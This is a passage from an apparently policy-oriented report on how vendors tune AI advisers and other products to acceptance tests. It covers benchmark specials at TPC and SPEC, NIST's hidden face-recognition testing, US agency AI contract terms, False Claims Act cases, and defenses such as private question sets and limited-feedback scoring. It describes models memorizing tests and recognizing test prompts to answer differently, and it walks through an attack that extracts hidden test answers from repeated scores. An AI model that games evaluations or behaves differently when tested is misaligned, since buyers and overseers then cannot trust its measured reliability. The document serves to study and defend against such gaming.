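| Selective analysis | Contractors analyzed about 12 seconds of the missile test's data | The vendor excludes answers that timed out or had the wrong format |
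| False records | Bradken's laboratory certified steel that had failed | The vendor changes answers before scoring them |

The comparison with AI models is weakest where a contractor submits a special product for testing. Steel castings and rifles vary, so a manufacturer can pick its best specimens for the test, and the buyer can't assume that the others are as good. Copies of a software file are identical. If the vendor hands over the model's files, the ministry can compute a short digital fingerprint of the files it tests and another of the files it later receives. If the two match, the vendor hasn't substituted a different model.

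But the answers also depend on the standing instructions, the temperature, the limit on answer length and the reference documents available. These settings are like the M16's ammunition, which was separate from the rifle but determined how it performed. A ministry that checks only the fingerprint would repeat the Army's mistake. If the vendor runs the adviser on its own servers, the ministry may not even be able to check the fingerprint, because it doesn't have the files.

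Software is much cheaper to test than military hardware. A live-fire shot can destroy a vehicle, and testing steel for toughness means breaking a piece of it, so military buyers have some excuse for using small samples and relying on the manufacturer's laboratory. The ministry can rerun 1,000 questions on the delivered adviser for very little money, which makes false records easier to catch than they were at Bradken. It can also ask for the vendor's raw answers, including those the vendor excluded, and compare them with the reported score, as investigators did with Bradken's test cards.

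Some kinds of AI tuning have no counterpart in the six cases. An AI model can memorize a test or learn a style that pleases the examiner, which nothing Northrop or Bradken made could do. A rifle also fires the same way whether or not it is being inspected, while an AI adviser may recognize a test prompt and answer it differently.

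## How have computing and biometric testers dealt with products tuned to the test?

Ordinary software can also behave differently in a test. A database can include a feature that only a benchmark needs. A compiler, the program that turns written code into processor instructions, can contain a shortcut that helps with little besides a test's code. Computer companies have advertised benchmark scores since the 1980s, so the organizations that run the benchmarks have had to decide which tuning is unfair. Face recognition testers have relied more on denying developers access to the test.

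### A database feature that few customers needed

In the mid-1980s, database companies compared their products with TP1, a benchmark that imitated cash-machine transactions, and nobody supervised the tests. In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 colleagues published a stricter version, but companies often dropped the requirements that lowered their scores. Eight companies formed the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in 1988 to write common tests and enforce their rules, according to *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998), a history by a member of the council's staff.

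The council's first benchmark, TPC-A, measured how many simple bank transactions a system could process each second, and at what cost. Companies had to publish a full report of each test. The best score rose from 33 transactions per second in July 1990 to a peak of 3,692. Shanley accepts that real systems had not improved that much. Early entrants had barely optimized their systems, and companies learned from one another how to run the test well. They also fixed performance faults the benchmark exposed, which helped customers.

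In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option called discrete transactions to its database solely to inflate its TPC-A scores. Standish said that a typical customer wouldn't use it. Oracle replied that it had followed the specification, which did not mention such features, and Shanley thinks this defense had some merit. The rules required commercially available software, and the option was part of the product that Oracle sold. The Texarkana teaching contractors had similarly argued that they had done what their agreement required.

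The TPC never decided whether Oracle's option was unfair, but in September 1993 it banned "benchmark specials", meaning anything that improves benchmark results but not real-world performance or pricing. The ban took effect for TPC-A in June 1994. Oracle chose not to test its option against the new rule and had withdrawn all its results by October, 18 months after the accusation.

To judge whether a feature is a special, TPC (2010) lists eight questions in the specification for a later benchmark, TPC-C:

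- Can customers get the feature, with documentation and support?
- Do restrictions limit its use beyond TPC benchmarks?
- Is it poorly integrated into the rest of the product?
- Does it exploit the benchmark's limited range of tasks in a way that would not generally work for real users?
- Does the vendor discourage customers from using it, or fail to promote it?
- Does it require unusual skill?
- Is its price unusual?
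- Do customers in that market use it or buy it, and how many?

No single answer decides the matter. The judges weigh all the evidence and ask whether a "clear preponderance" points to a special. They don't need to be certain or to prove what the vendor intended. Most of the questions concern how the vendor sells the feature and who uses it, which outsiders can often find out. A fully documented feature could still fail because hardly anyone uses it.

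Anyone can challenge a published TPC result. A technical board investigates, and the whole council votes. The council can fine companies, and it removes results that seriously break the rules from its official list. But by then the vendor has already advertised the score, so in late 1993 the council also began to require certified auditors to approve every result before publication. Shanley calls the auditing very effective but doesn't say how many results the auditors stopped.

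The ban removed the disputed results, but companies could still raise their scores through practice. The best TPC-C score rose from 54 orders per minute in 1992 to 52,871 in early 1998, and Shanley again attributes part of the rise to companies learning how to run the test. In the specification, the TPC warns buyers not to use the benchmark in place of tests with their own applications. TPC's *Press Releases* also show that it reprimanded Oracle in 2009 for breaking its advertising rules.

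### Intel's compiler and one test in ten

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes a widely used set of processor tests. The tester compiles, runs and times code that SPEC supplies from real applications, so the choice of compiler affects the score. Chips and Cheese (2024), a hardware analysis site, avoided vendors' own compilers in its tests but noted that many published results use them and may be higher as a result. Buyers consult these scores at least sometimes. For example, a Polish purchasing website hosts a printout of SPEC's *CPU2017 Integer Rate Result* (2021) for a Dell server.

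In its rules for the CPU 2017 tests, SPEC (2020) allows an optimization only if it improves performance for a class of programs larger than the tests. The vendor must also recommend it for such a class, document it and support it. SPEC admits that a legitimate optimization that happens to help a benchmark is sometimes hard to distinguish from one that targets only that benchmark.

In February 2024, SPEC added a warning to many results that used Intel's compiler. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) gave the first count, and Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* later reported more than 2,600. Most of the results were for servers with Intel's Sapphire Rapids processors. SPEC ruled that the compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up one test, which converts XML documents into other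 formats, and that the method had "narrow applicability".

The overall score is the geometric mean of ten tests, so a gain on one test is diluted:

Overall speedup = (speedup on one test)^(1/10)

If the optimization made the XML test 50% faster, the overall score would rise by about 4%. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* estimates that the real effect was also a single-digit percentage. A 4% gain could still decide a purchase, for example by lifting a server from 193 to 201 when a tender requires a score of 200.

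TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* reports that an internal SPEC audit led to the finding. The published scores also contained a clue. ServeTheHome compared a flagged result with one for a newer, faster Intel processor whose compiler lacked the optimization. The newer processor scored higher on nine of the ten tests but much lower on the XML test, although the two processors have nearly identical cores.

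SPEC's members judged the case. They include Intel, its rival AMD, and server makers such as Dell and HPE, according to heise online's *Most important server CPU benchmark gets an update after 9 years*. Rivals have the expertise and the motive to find unfair tuning, but they may hesitate to set a strict precedent that would also apply to their own compilers.

The penalty was milder than the headlines suggested, since SPEC left the old results in its database for historical reference and only refused to publish new ones that used the optimization. Intel had already dropped the optimization from a 2023 version of the compiler, though it isn't clear whether pressure from SPEC was the reason. ServeTheHome suspects that SPEC had found the problem some time before it added the warnings. One flagged result (SPEC, 2022) dates from December 2022, so a buyer could have relied on it for about 14 months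 without any warning.

Unlike the TPC, SPEC has no independent auditors. It assumes that testers are honest and relies on others being able to reproduce their results. Reproducing the result doesn't help much here, because anyone who used the same compiler would have gotten the same inflated score.

### A numerical test of generality

SPEC (2026) released a replacement suite in May 2026, with 52 tests instead of 43 and more than twice as much code. The new rules ban benchmark specials by name and explain how to identify them.

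An optimization is a special if it checks for SPEC-specific information, such as the name of a test program. It is also a special if the compiler contains parts of a test's code or data, or if the method depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC test before compilation. It is not a special if it speeds up at least one independently written piece of real-world code by more than 1.75%. To measure the speedup, the tester compares the median of ten runs with the optimization on to the median of ten runs with it off.

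When the evidence satisfies both definitions or neither, SPEC weighs other signs, such as whether a real program would meet the conditions that trigger the optimization, or whether a community compiler has adopted it. SPEC must be able to review the source code and inputs of any program offered as evidence.

The 1.75% threshold is low. An optimization that made a SPEC test 50% faster and one independent program 2% faster would pass, unless it also met the definition of a special. Most of its gain on the SPEC test would still be test-specific tuning in the sense that matters to the ministry. SPEC's rule is better suited to catching optimizations that speed up only the test than to ensuring that customers get the gain the score suggests.

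SPEC lets testers search for the compiler settings that suit the tests best, and it defines two scores that separate out the effect of some of this tuning. The base score requires one set of compiler settings for a whole group of tests, while the optional peak score lets the tester choose settings for each test. The Dell server in the Polish printout had a base score of 201 and a peak score of 209, so choosing settings test by test raised the score by about 4%, roughly as much as a hidden 50% gain on one test would. Buyers can see the difference because SPEC requires testers to disclose the base score and all their tuning.

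These rules are only a few months old, so it's too early to tell how well they will work in a dispute.

### Face recognition tests that developers don't run

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) controls the test instead of judging how developers tuned their products. In NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), a developer fits its software to a standard interface, checks it with a validation package, encrypts it and sends it to NIST. NIST can then run every developer's software on the same data without giving the developers a copy, which makes it much harder for them to train on the test.

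NIST will also publish developers' results under their organization's name, according to its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021). On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, some companies could test private variants and publish only the score they liked.

Developers can tune a product to a hidden test if they can enter it repeatedly. A developer that submits many versions can advertise the luckiest one, like the vendor with 27 variants, and can learn from the published scores which changes helped on the hidden data. A tester therefore has to limit submissions or replace the test data from time to time.

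Regulators can use the published results to check what a vendor tells its customers. IntelliVision sold face recognition software for products such as home security systems. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, alleged in *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* that the company told trade customers its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. IntelliVision had submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, but as of December 2023 none was among NIST's 100 best by false non-match rate, which is how often software fails to recognize that two pictures show the same person.

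The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision advertised "zero gender or racial bias" although NIST's results showed different error rates by sex and region of birth. The agency said the company had trained its software on pictures of about 100,000 people, plus altered copies, rather than on the millions of faces it advertised.

IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on these allegations. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech's Unbacked Claims* (2024) reported that the proposed order would bar claims about bias unless the company had "competent and reliable testing". According to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, the FTC's final order, issued in January 2025, also restricts claims about accuracy.

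The FTC did not accuse IntelliVision of tuning its software to NIST's test. The independent public score was useful in this case because the FTC could compare the company's claims with results the company did not control. But publishing the results did not stop IntelliVision from advertising its software as free of racial bias until early 2024, even though customers could have looked up the results on NIST's website.

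A NIST score also applies only to the software the developer submitted. A vendor could send NIST a large, slow algorithm and sell customers a smaller one that runs on a cheap camera. A buyer relying on the ranking needs separate evidence that it is getting the same software NIST tested, such as a matching cryptographic hash. The TPC and SPEC reduce this problem by requiring testers to use components that customers can obtain.

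### Applying the rules to language models

SPEC requires an optimization to help programs other than the benchmark, and that rule carries over well to language models. Tuning should also raise a model's score on equivalent questions it hasn't seen. In the invented example, tuning raised the adviser's score by eight points on the public benchmark but by only one point on new questions. The ministry can detect that gap without knowing how the vendor tuned the model.

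The other checks carry over less evenly.

| What the tester wants to know | Compiler or database | The ministry's adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change help beyond the test? | Run independent programs with the feature on and off | Ask new questions before and after the change |
| Does the product contain the test? | Inspect the code | Search the vendor's training data, or probe the model for memorized answers |
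| Did the tester use special settings? | Read the disclosed settings | Read the standing instructions, temperature and tool settings |
| Do ordinary customers use the feature? | Look at sales and documentation | Ask whether other customers get the same version |

Settings are the easiest part to check because the adviser's standing instructions are text that an inspector can read, like a list of compiler settings. The ministry could also copy the rule for SPEC's base score by requiring the vendor to use one set of instructions for every test and for the delivered product.

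Checking what training did to a model is harder. An engineer can usually switch off a compiler optimization because it is a distinct piece of code, but training adjusts a very large number of values inside a model together, so there's no equivalent switch. The vendor could give the ministry a copy of the model saved just before its honesty training, and the ministry could run both copies on the public benchmark and on new questions. But the ministry would have to trust the vendor to supply the right copy, and the model may have learned the test answers long before that copy was saved. Searching the training data for test questions also has limits, because standard searches miss reworded versions, as Yang and colleagues showed.

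Measuring a small gain also takes more work for the ministry than for processor testers. SPEC's 1.75% threshold, applied to an adviser that scores 78%, would be a gain of about 1.4 points. If the errors of the old and new versions were unrelated, the ministry would need about 7,400 new questions for each version for a gain of that size to be twice its standard error. It would need only about 1,100 if both versions answered the same questions and exactly one version was right on 5% of them. Processor testers can usually repeat a run for a few more hours, but the ministry has to write new questions and check the answers.

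The ministry would also lose the help of outside critics. A consulting firm raised the complaint against Oracle, and any SPEC member can demand the raw files behind a publicly claimed result, and the tester must supply them within 10 working days. But acceptance test results often stay between the buyer and the vendor, so competitors can't point out a suspicious score. A defense ministry may have good reasons to keep the questions secret, but it could still let outside experts examine the settings and the raw answers.

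NIST is extending hidden testing to newer models. It announced a voluntary program, AI Technology Evaluation, that tests models on blind data in a closed environment to reduce contamination. In the first three tasks, models that handle both pictures and text analyze images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None of these tasks tests honesty or calibration.

This design requires the tester to run the model somewhere the vendor doesn't control. Face recognition developers already send NIST their software, but many language model vendors run their models only on their own servers. If the ministry has to send its questions to those servers, the vendor could record them during the first test and train on them before the next one.

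## What do government AI contracts require today, and when is tuning to the test a breach?

US agencies have begun to require truthfulness in their AI contracts, but they leave most of the testing to vendors. Neither OMB's memorandum on truthful and neutral models nor the Energy Department's contract clause based on it names a benchmark or sets a minimum score. Accounts of newer terms from the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, mention neither. Vendors under these terms have no fixed target like the ministry's 85%, but they can usually choose which test to report.

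### The order for objectivity benchmarks

The Pentagon came closest to naming a metric in January 2026, when Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to "establish benchmarks for model objectivity as a primary procurement criterion within 90 days". The order appeared in an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The deadline was April 9, and it is unclear whether the office met it. Two press accounts of the department's October purchasing guidance don't mention such benchmarks, though the office may have issued them internally.

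Hegseth's reason was that ideological "tuning" interferes with a model's ability to give objectively truthful answers. But a test for ideological bias measures something narrower than truthfulness, honesty or calibration. An adviser that gives the old 60-ton limit for a bridge is wrong without being ideological. OMB mentions testing for bias by comparing a model's answers to paired prompts on political topics. An adviser that refuses both prompts would pass because it treats the two sides equally, just as an adviser can pass MASK by evading.

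A critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* agrees that military AI needs accurate outputs but objects that objectivity is much harder to define and measure than the order suggests. The critic asks what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targeting priorities. Nobody knows the correct answers to such questions when officers need them, so a benchmark would probably cover easier ones.

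Other parts of the strategy leave little time for careful testing. Hegseth also made it a primary criterion that the department be able to deploy vendors' latest models within 30 days of public release. To test each release on unseen questions, the department would need to have them ready in advance. He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and ordered the creation of a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. He argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

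Hegseth also ordered metrics for each AI system's usage and effect on missions, and he wants funding decisions to rest mainly on those metrics. A vendor could raise usage by making its system less honest, because a system that tells officers what they hope to hear might attract more use than one that often admits it is unsure.

### Who runs the tests?

OMB's December 2025 memorandum lets an agency ask a vendor for honesty scores if the agency decides that the planned use calls for more than the basic documents. The vendor supplies the scores and can pick the benchmark, the settings and the scoring rule.

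OMB relies on documents partly because agencies often buy a model through a reseller or as part of a larger product, and the reseller may know little about how the developer built it. OMB also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring sensitive technical data such as model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Without the weights, a buyer can't compare the fingerprints of the tested and delivered models.

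The memorandum requires each agency to set up a way for its staff to report outputs that violate the principles, which gives agencies one source of evidence that vendors don't control. The requirements expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

The Energy Department turned these principles into contract wording in May 2026. Under its clause, the contractor warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers, including "evaluation on appropriate benchmarks". The contractor runs the evaluations, keeps the records, rechecks its compliance every year and gives the department a summary on request. Because the warranty covers the process, a vendor that ran a suitable benchmark and scored badly could still argue that it had met this part of the warranty.

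The clause is less clear about who writes the tests for bias. The contractor must evaluate its system on "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which could mean that either the contractor or the department writes the questions. If the contractor writes them, government approval is the only check on whether they are too easy.

An individual Energy Department contract could still set a numerical threshold. In the letter that introduced the clause, the department told its purchasing officials to include "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds" in solicitations, but it did not set any. It also ordered validation tests for accuracy and bias before deployment, but did not say who should run them.

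GSA weakened its wording on truthfulness before its terms took effect. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the June 2026 draft would have required contractors to ensure that a model was truthful. The final clause, issued on September 28, requires only "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy. A vendor can meet that standard by showing what it tried, even if the model still makes many errors.

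As quoted in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the same sentence in the final clause requires the contractor, rather than the model, to acknowledge uncertainty. On a literal reading, a line in the user guide might satisfy this requirement. GSA presumably meant that the model should acknowledge uncertainty, but even then a fixed caveat under every answer might be enough.

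Under the clause, GSA can run its own automated assessments of models for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". Because GSA chooses the factors, a vendor can't be sure what a test will contain, which makes it harder to tune a model to it. But GSA doesn't have to test, so some models may never be tested. It can also suspend the use of a model at any time.

The contractor must report within seven calendar days any material change that makes a model's outputs less truthful. It needs a measure of truthfulness to notice such a change, and GSA lets it choose the measure. A vendor that relies on a public benchmark it has tuned for may see no drop in its score while answers to other questions get worse. The clause took effect on October 19, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. GSA plans formal rulemaking with public comment,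 so the wording could change again.

The Pentagon issued its own templates the day after GSA's clause took effect. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three: a memorandum in which the buying office selects the documents it needs, wording for solicitations, and wording for contracts. For riskier uses, officials may ask how the vendor trained and evaluated the model. As under OMB's memorandum, the vendor mostly runs the tests and the buyer reads the results.

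The Pentagon's guidance also sets a complaint procedure. According to MeriTalk, a contractor has 15 business days to respond after the department sends written notice of outputs that seem to break the principles. This gives the buyer evidence from actual use, but a vendor may respond with a narrow fix. If the ministry sent a notice listing 20 wrong load limits, the vendor could add the 20 correct figures to the adviser's standing instructions. It could then truthfully reply that it had corrected every answer in the notice, even though the adviser might still rely on obsolete manuals for every other bridge.

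No widely reported defense contract sets a numerical threshold for honesty or calibration. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon lets each part of the department tailor its terms, and few of the resulting requirements are public. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the lack of standardized benchmarks is worst for uses that are open-ended or change over time, which would include an adviser like the ministry's. ExecutiveGov reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, has sought a system for testing new models against mission-specific benchmarks.

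### Objections to vague terms

Critics of these terms disagree about which side the vagueness harms. In August 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and three other advocacy groups urged GSA to remove the "unbiased AI principles", which EPIC (2026) called ill-defined. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major objections to the June draft, though their complaints also covered other matters, such as the treatment of open-source AI.

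GSA then removed most references to the principles, including the list itself. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who thinks the changes show how unworkable the requirement was, "both technically and contractually". A GSA spokesperson said the agency wanted to reduce duplicate compliance work, clarify what contractors must do and make the terms more workable for commercial vendors. Contractors must still provide documentation and testing methods related to the principles on request.

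Some of the remaining wording is hard to test against. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that she supports evaluating models for bias but does not know exactly what GSA means by "unsolicited ideological content". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still use "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" to pressure a vendor, though he considers the final clause better balanced than the drafts.

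The Pentagon's guidance raises a similar problem. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that officials could apply the guidance's broad language unevenly and that this could deter smaller contractors. John Tenaglia, the Pentagon official who issued the guidance, designed it to be flexible so that each office could fit the terms to the context and risk of its purchase. That is reasonable, since a tool that drafts emails needs less scrutiny than one that gives bridge limits, but two offices could reach different conclusions about the same answer from the same model.

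Vague contract terms protect the buyer against one kind of tuning, because a vendor can't train on a test that nobody has named. They also make it harder to prove that a vendor fell short. The vendor may instead tune to the people who enforce the terms. If officials mostly complain about the model's answers to political questions, the vendor has a reason to make the model cautious about politics and leave its answers about logistics alone.

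### When has a vendor kept its promise?

Suppose the ministry were a US agency and its contract contained only the two conditions on the benchmark score and the ECE. A vendor trains its adviser on reworded benchmark questions, and the adviser scores 86% with an ECE of 0.04. The vendor would normally have fulfilled the contract, because US courts begin with a contract's words and the ministry asked for a score. If the wording is ambiguous, courts often read it against the party that drafted it, which in federal purchasing is usually the government.

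The ministry could argue that the vendor acted in bad faith. US law implies a duty of good faith in every contract, and a party can breach that duty by depriving the other side of the benefit that side reasonably expected. Training on the answers to an acceptance test fits that description better than practicing on similar questions. But courts are reluctant to use this duty to add obligations that the parties could have written into the contract, and the ministry could have banned training on the benchmark.

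Tuning is much more likely to be a breach if some other term covers it. The contract might ban the use of test questions in training, or require the vendor to deliver the adviser with the settings used in the test. A general promise can also matter. Standard federal terms for commercial products have long included a warranty that the product is fit for the particular purpose described in the contract. If the ministry's contract described that purpose as answering staff officers' questions about current regulations, the adviser could breach the warranty even with a score of 86%.

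The Energy Department's clause bars the contractor from designing or configuring the system in a way that "obscures or misrepresents the limits of the system's reliability". A system that states 70% confidence in every answer has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero if 70% of its answers are correct. The department could still argue that it obscures those limits by presenting strong and weak answers as equally reliable. The contractor could reply that the average was accurate and that its documentation explained the figure. The clause is too new for us to know which argument would win.

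The other promise covers performance after delivery. If the department reports repeated inaccurate answers in uses relevant to its work, the contractor must take reasonable corrective measures at no extra cost. A benchmark score would not release the contractor from this duty, which limits what a vendor can gain by tuning. But the department has to notice the errors first, and its staff will miss many of them if the adviser sounds confident.

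If the buyer discovers the tuning only after acceptance, the standard inspection clause for fixed-price supplies limits its remedies. Acceptance is final except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, or other exceptions in the contract. A latent defect is one that a reasonable inspection would not have found. The vendor could argue that the weakness was not latent because the buyer would have found it by asking new questions.

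### When does a score become a false claim?

A breach of contract usually leads to repairs, a lower price or termination, but a false claim is more serious. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment, or makes a false statement that is material to one, can owe the government three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so the government does not have to prove that the vendor intended to defraud it.

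The same reported score of 86% can be true or false depending on what the vendor did and what it said about the score. These examples are invented, and the last column gives the likely position rather than a settled rule.

| What the vendor tells the agency | What it did | Is the statement false? |
|---|---|---|
| "The adviser scored 86% on the named benchmark." | It trained on reworded questions, then ran the benchmark properly | Probably not, on its own |
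| "The adviser scored 86% on the named benchmark." | It changed some answers before scoring them | Yes |
| "The adviser scored 86%, and we did not train it on the benchmark." | It trained on reworded questions | Probably, though it may argue that reworded questions are not the benchmark |
| "The adviser answers 86% of officers' questions honestly." | It measured 86% on the benchmark and 79% on new questions | Yes, if the new questions resemble the ones officers ask |

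A true statement can also mislead by leaving something out, an issue the Supreme Court considered in *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). A teenager covered by Massachusetts's Medicaid program died after treatment at a mental health clinic. Her parents learned that many of the staff lacked the required licenses or supervision. They sued under the False Claims Act because the clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for specific services and staff qualifications.

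The Court held that a bill can be false without an express lie, at least when it makes specific representations about the goods or services and the seller's silence about breaking a material requirement makes those representations misleading half-truths. The Court gave the example of a seller of land who tells a buyer about two possible new roads nearby but not about a third that might cut through the property.

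A tuned score could be a half-truth of this kind. Suppose the contract requires the vendor to disclose any training on the benchmark, and the vendor trains on it but bills for "an adviser that met the honesty requirement at 86%" without disclosing the training. The vendor has made a specific representation and omitted a breach that changes what it means. Without the disclosure term, the case is much weaker, because the vendor's silence breaks no requirement.

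The government must also show that the falsehood was material, meaning it could influence the decision to pay. In *Escobar*, the Court called this standard "demanding" and held that a requirement is not material merely because the government labels it a condition of payment. Courts consider that label as evidence, along with how the government behaves. If officials know that a contractor has broken a requirement and still pay in full, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

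OMB's instruction to mark requirements as material therefore helps an agency but doesn't settle whether they are material. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) warns vendors to review the new clauses carefully to reduce the risk of termination or legal exposure. The Energy Department went further by making compliance a condition of its duty to accept and pay for deliverables. But if its officials routinely paid vendors they knew had skipped their evaluations, a court would probably treat the condition as a formality.

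Conduct before a dispute matters for the same reason. If the adviser scores 82% against the ministry's pass mark of 85% and an official knowingly accepts it to avoid delay, the government will struggle to argue later that the missing three points were essential. The Army would have had similar difficulty with the M16, because its officials knew which propellant Colt's used in the acceptance test. An agency that wants to keep its rights should record the failure and accept the product only on stated conditions.

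A vendor probably did not act knowingly if benchmark questions entered its training data by accident and an ordinary search for them found none. But if its engineers told managers that the model could recite the test and the managers decided not to investigate, the government could argue deliberate ignorance.

### Two settlements over self-reported scores

No reported False Claims Act case concerns a model tuned to an honesty benchmark. The nearest parallels are cases about cybersecurity, where defense contractors grade themselves against 110 NIST security requirements. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it has not met, so the score can fall as low as −203. The contractor enters its score in a Pentagon database, which contracting officers check before awarding work.

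MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. According to the Justice Department's account of the March 2025 settlement, an outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was actually −142. MORSECORP did not correct the entry until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed the company. It paid $4.6 million and admitted these facts in the settlement.

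In September 2025, Georgia Tech Research Corporation, which handles the university's research contracts, paid $875,000 to settle a case about Air Force and defense research contracts. The government alleged that a university laboratory had not run antivirus software on its computers while it did sensitive cyber-defense work. It also alleged that the university had reported a false score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist. The settlement included no finding of liability.

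MORSECORP's score was wrong under the scoring rule itself, and repeating the assessment correctly would have given a much lower number. Rerunning a benchmark confirms a tuned score, so recalculating the 86% would not be enough to build a case. The government would have to find something else that the vendor said or concealed.

The allegations against Georgia Tech more closely resemble one kind of AI tuning. The score at issue was allegedly for something other than the system that did the government's work, as if an AI vendor had tested its adviser with web search and then delivered it without web search.

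MORSECORP's delay also shows a risk for vendors whose original scores were honest mistakes. Suppose a vendor reports 86% and discovers a year later that its training data contained the benchmark. If it repeats the score in its next annual report under the Energy Department's clause, it can no longer claim ignorance. It would be safer to correct the record before the department asks and also report a score on new questions.

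Both cases began with whistleblower lawsuits by people who knew the organizations' security practices. Both settled, so no court ruled in either case on whether a self-reported score was material to payment. An AI vendor could distinguish them further by pointing out that the security requirements list specific steps, such as controlling access to computers, and no comparable list exists for honesty.

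The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reports that on July 13 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its cybersecurity certification program. Starting on November 10, 2026, that phase would have required outside assessments for many contracts that involve sensitive information, so the Pentagon would have relied less on contractors' own scores.

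## How can a buyer set a metric that is hard to game?

A buyer that doesn't want to depend on a vendor's own score has to control the test's questions, number of attempts, settings or timing. Each control prevents some kinds of tuning but not others, and each has drawbacks.

### Private questions

A private test set contains questions the vendor has not seen and cannot train on. It stops a vendor from memorizing answers, training on reworded questions or picking the model variant that happens to suit a public benchmark. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, says evaluators can reduce contamination by keeping a benchmark's questions, answers or both private. Hiding only the answers protects less, because a vendor can pay experts to answer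 the public questions, then train the model on their answers.

The ministry should own the questions. If it licenses them from a company that also works for AI developers, it has to rely on that company's promises, as outsiders did with OpenAI and FrontierMath.

Even if the test questions are private, a vendor can train its adviser on the style of the test, and the model may still recognize the questions as a test. The ministry can reduce both problems by taking its questions from real requests by staff officers, with their typing errors and missing context, so that preparing for the test is much the same as preparing for the job.

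If an officer needs an hour to write each test question and a colleague needs half an hour to check it, 1,000 questions take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work for one person.

The questions also stop being private once a vendor's own servers process them. A contract can forbid the vendor from keeping them, but the ministry would have trouble detecting a breach. It's safer to run the adviser on the ministry's own network or to have a neutral tester run it. If the vendor refuses to hand over the model, the ministry can use each set of questions once per vendor and treat that set as public afterward.

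Replacing questions on a schedule limits the damage from leaks and removes questions about regulations that have changed. Suppose the ministry tests the adviser every three months and replaces 250 of its 1,000 questions each time. If old questions have leaked, the adviser should score higher on the 750 old questions than on the 250 new ones. With a score of about 80%, the standard error of that difference is 2.9 points, so the ministry would notice a leak that raised the score on old questions by six points or more but could easily miss one that raised it by three. Replacing questions also makes scores from different quarters harder to compare. The ministry can correct for this by running an old model, whose files never change, on every set.

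### Fewer attempts and less feedback

A vendor can learn about hidden questions from its scores alone. Suppose the private set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the vendor can submit any number of answer lists and see the score for each. It submits 100 lists of random answers, which score about 50% each, give or take 1.6 points. It then reverses every list that scored below 50% and takes the majority answer to each question. The combined list will score about 60%, though the vendor never read a question and would still be guessing on a new test, where it would score about 50%. *The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, describes an attack of this kind. A vendor that has to submit a model can do something similar, more slowly, by keeping whichever training changes happen to raise the score.

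The simplest defense is to allow only one or two attempts. An honest vendor may then fail because of a formatting fault, so the ministry should also publish practice questions in the same format.

If the ministry wants to give feedback during development, it can use Blum and Hardt's method, which was designed for machine learning competitions. Applied to the adviser, it works like this:

1. The vendor submits a version, and the ministry scores it on the private questions.
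2. If the score beats the last reported score by more than a fixed step, such as 3 points, the ministry reports the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, the ministry repeats the last reported score.

If four versions score 78.0%, 79.4%, 77.1% and 81.6%, the ministry reports 78%, 78%, 78% and 81%. The vendor can't tell that the second version did slightly better than the third, so it can't raise its score by accumulating small lucky gains. In the attack with random answers, the ministry would report the same figure for almost every list.

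Blum and Hardt prove that the gap between the best reported score and the true best is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n questions. For 100 submissions and 1,000 questions, that is about 23 percentage points, so the proof guarantees little for a test of this size, though the method may do much better in practice. The method also hides real gains smaller than the step.

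Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues proposed a different method in *The reusable holdout* (2015). A holdout is data that an analyst sets aside to check a result. Their method needs a public set and a private set drawn from the same pool:

1. The vendor reports the adviser's score on the public questions and submits the adviser.
2. The ministry scores it on the private questions and compares the two scores, adding a little random noise to the comparison.
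3. If the scores are close, the ministry simply repeats the public score, so the vendor learns only that it held up.
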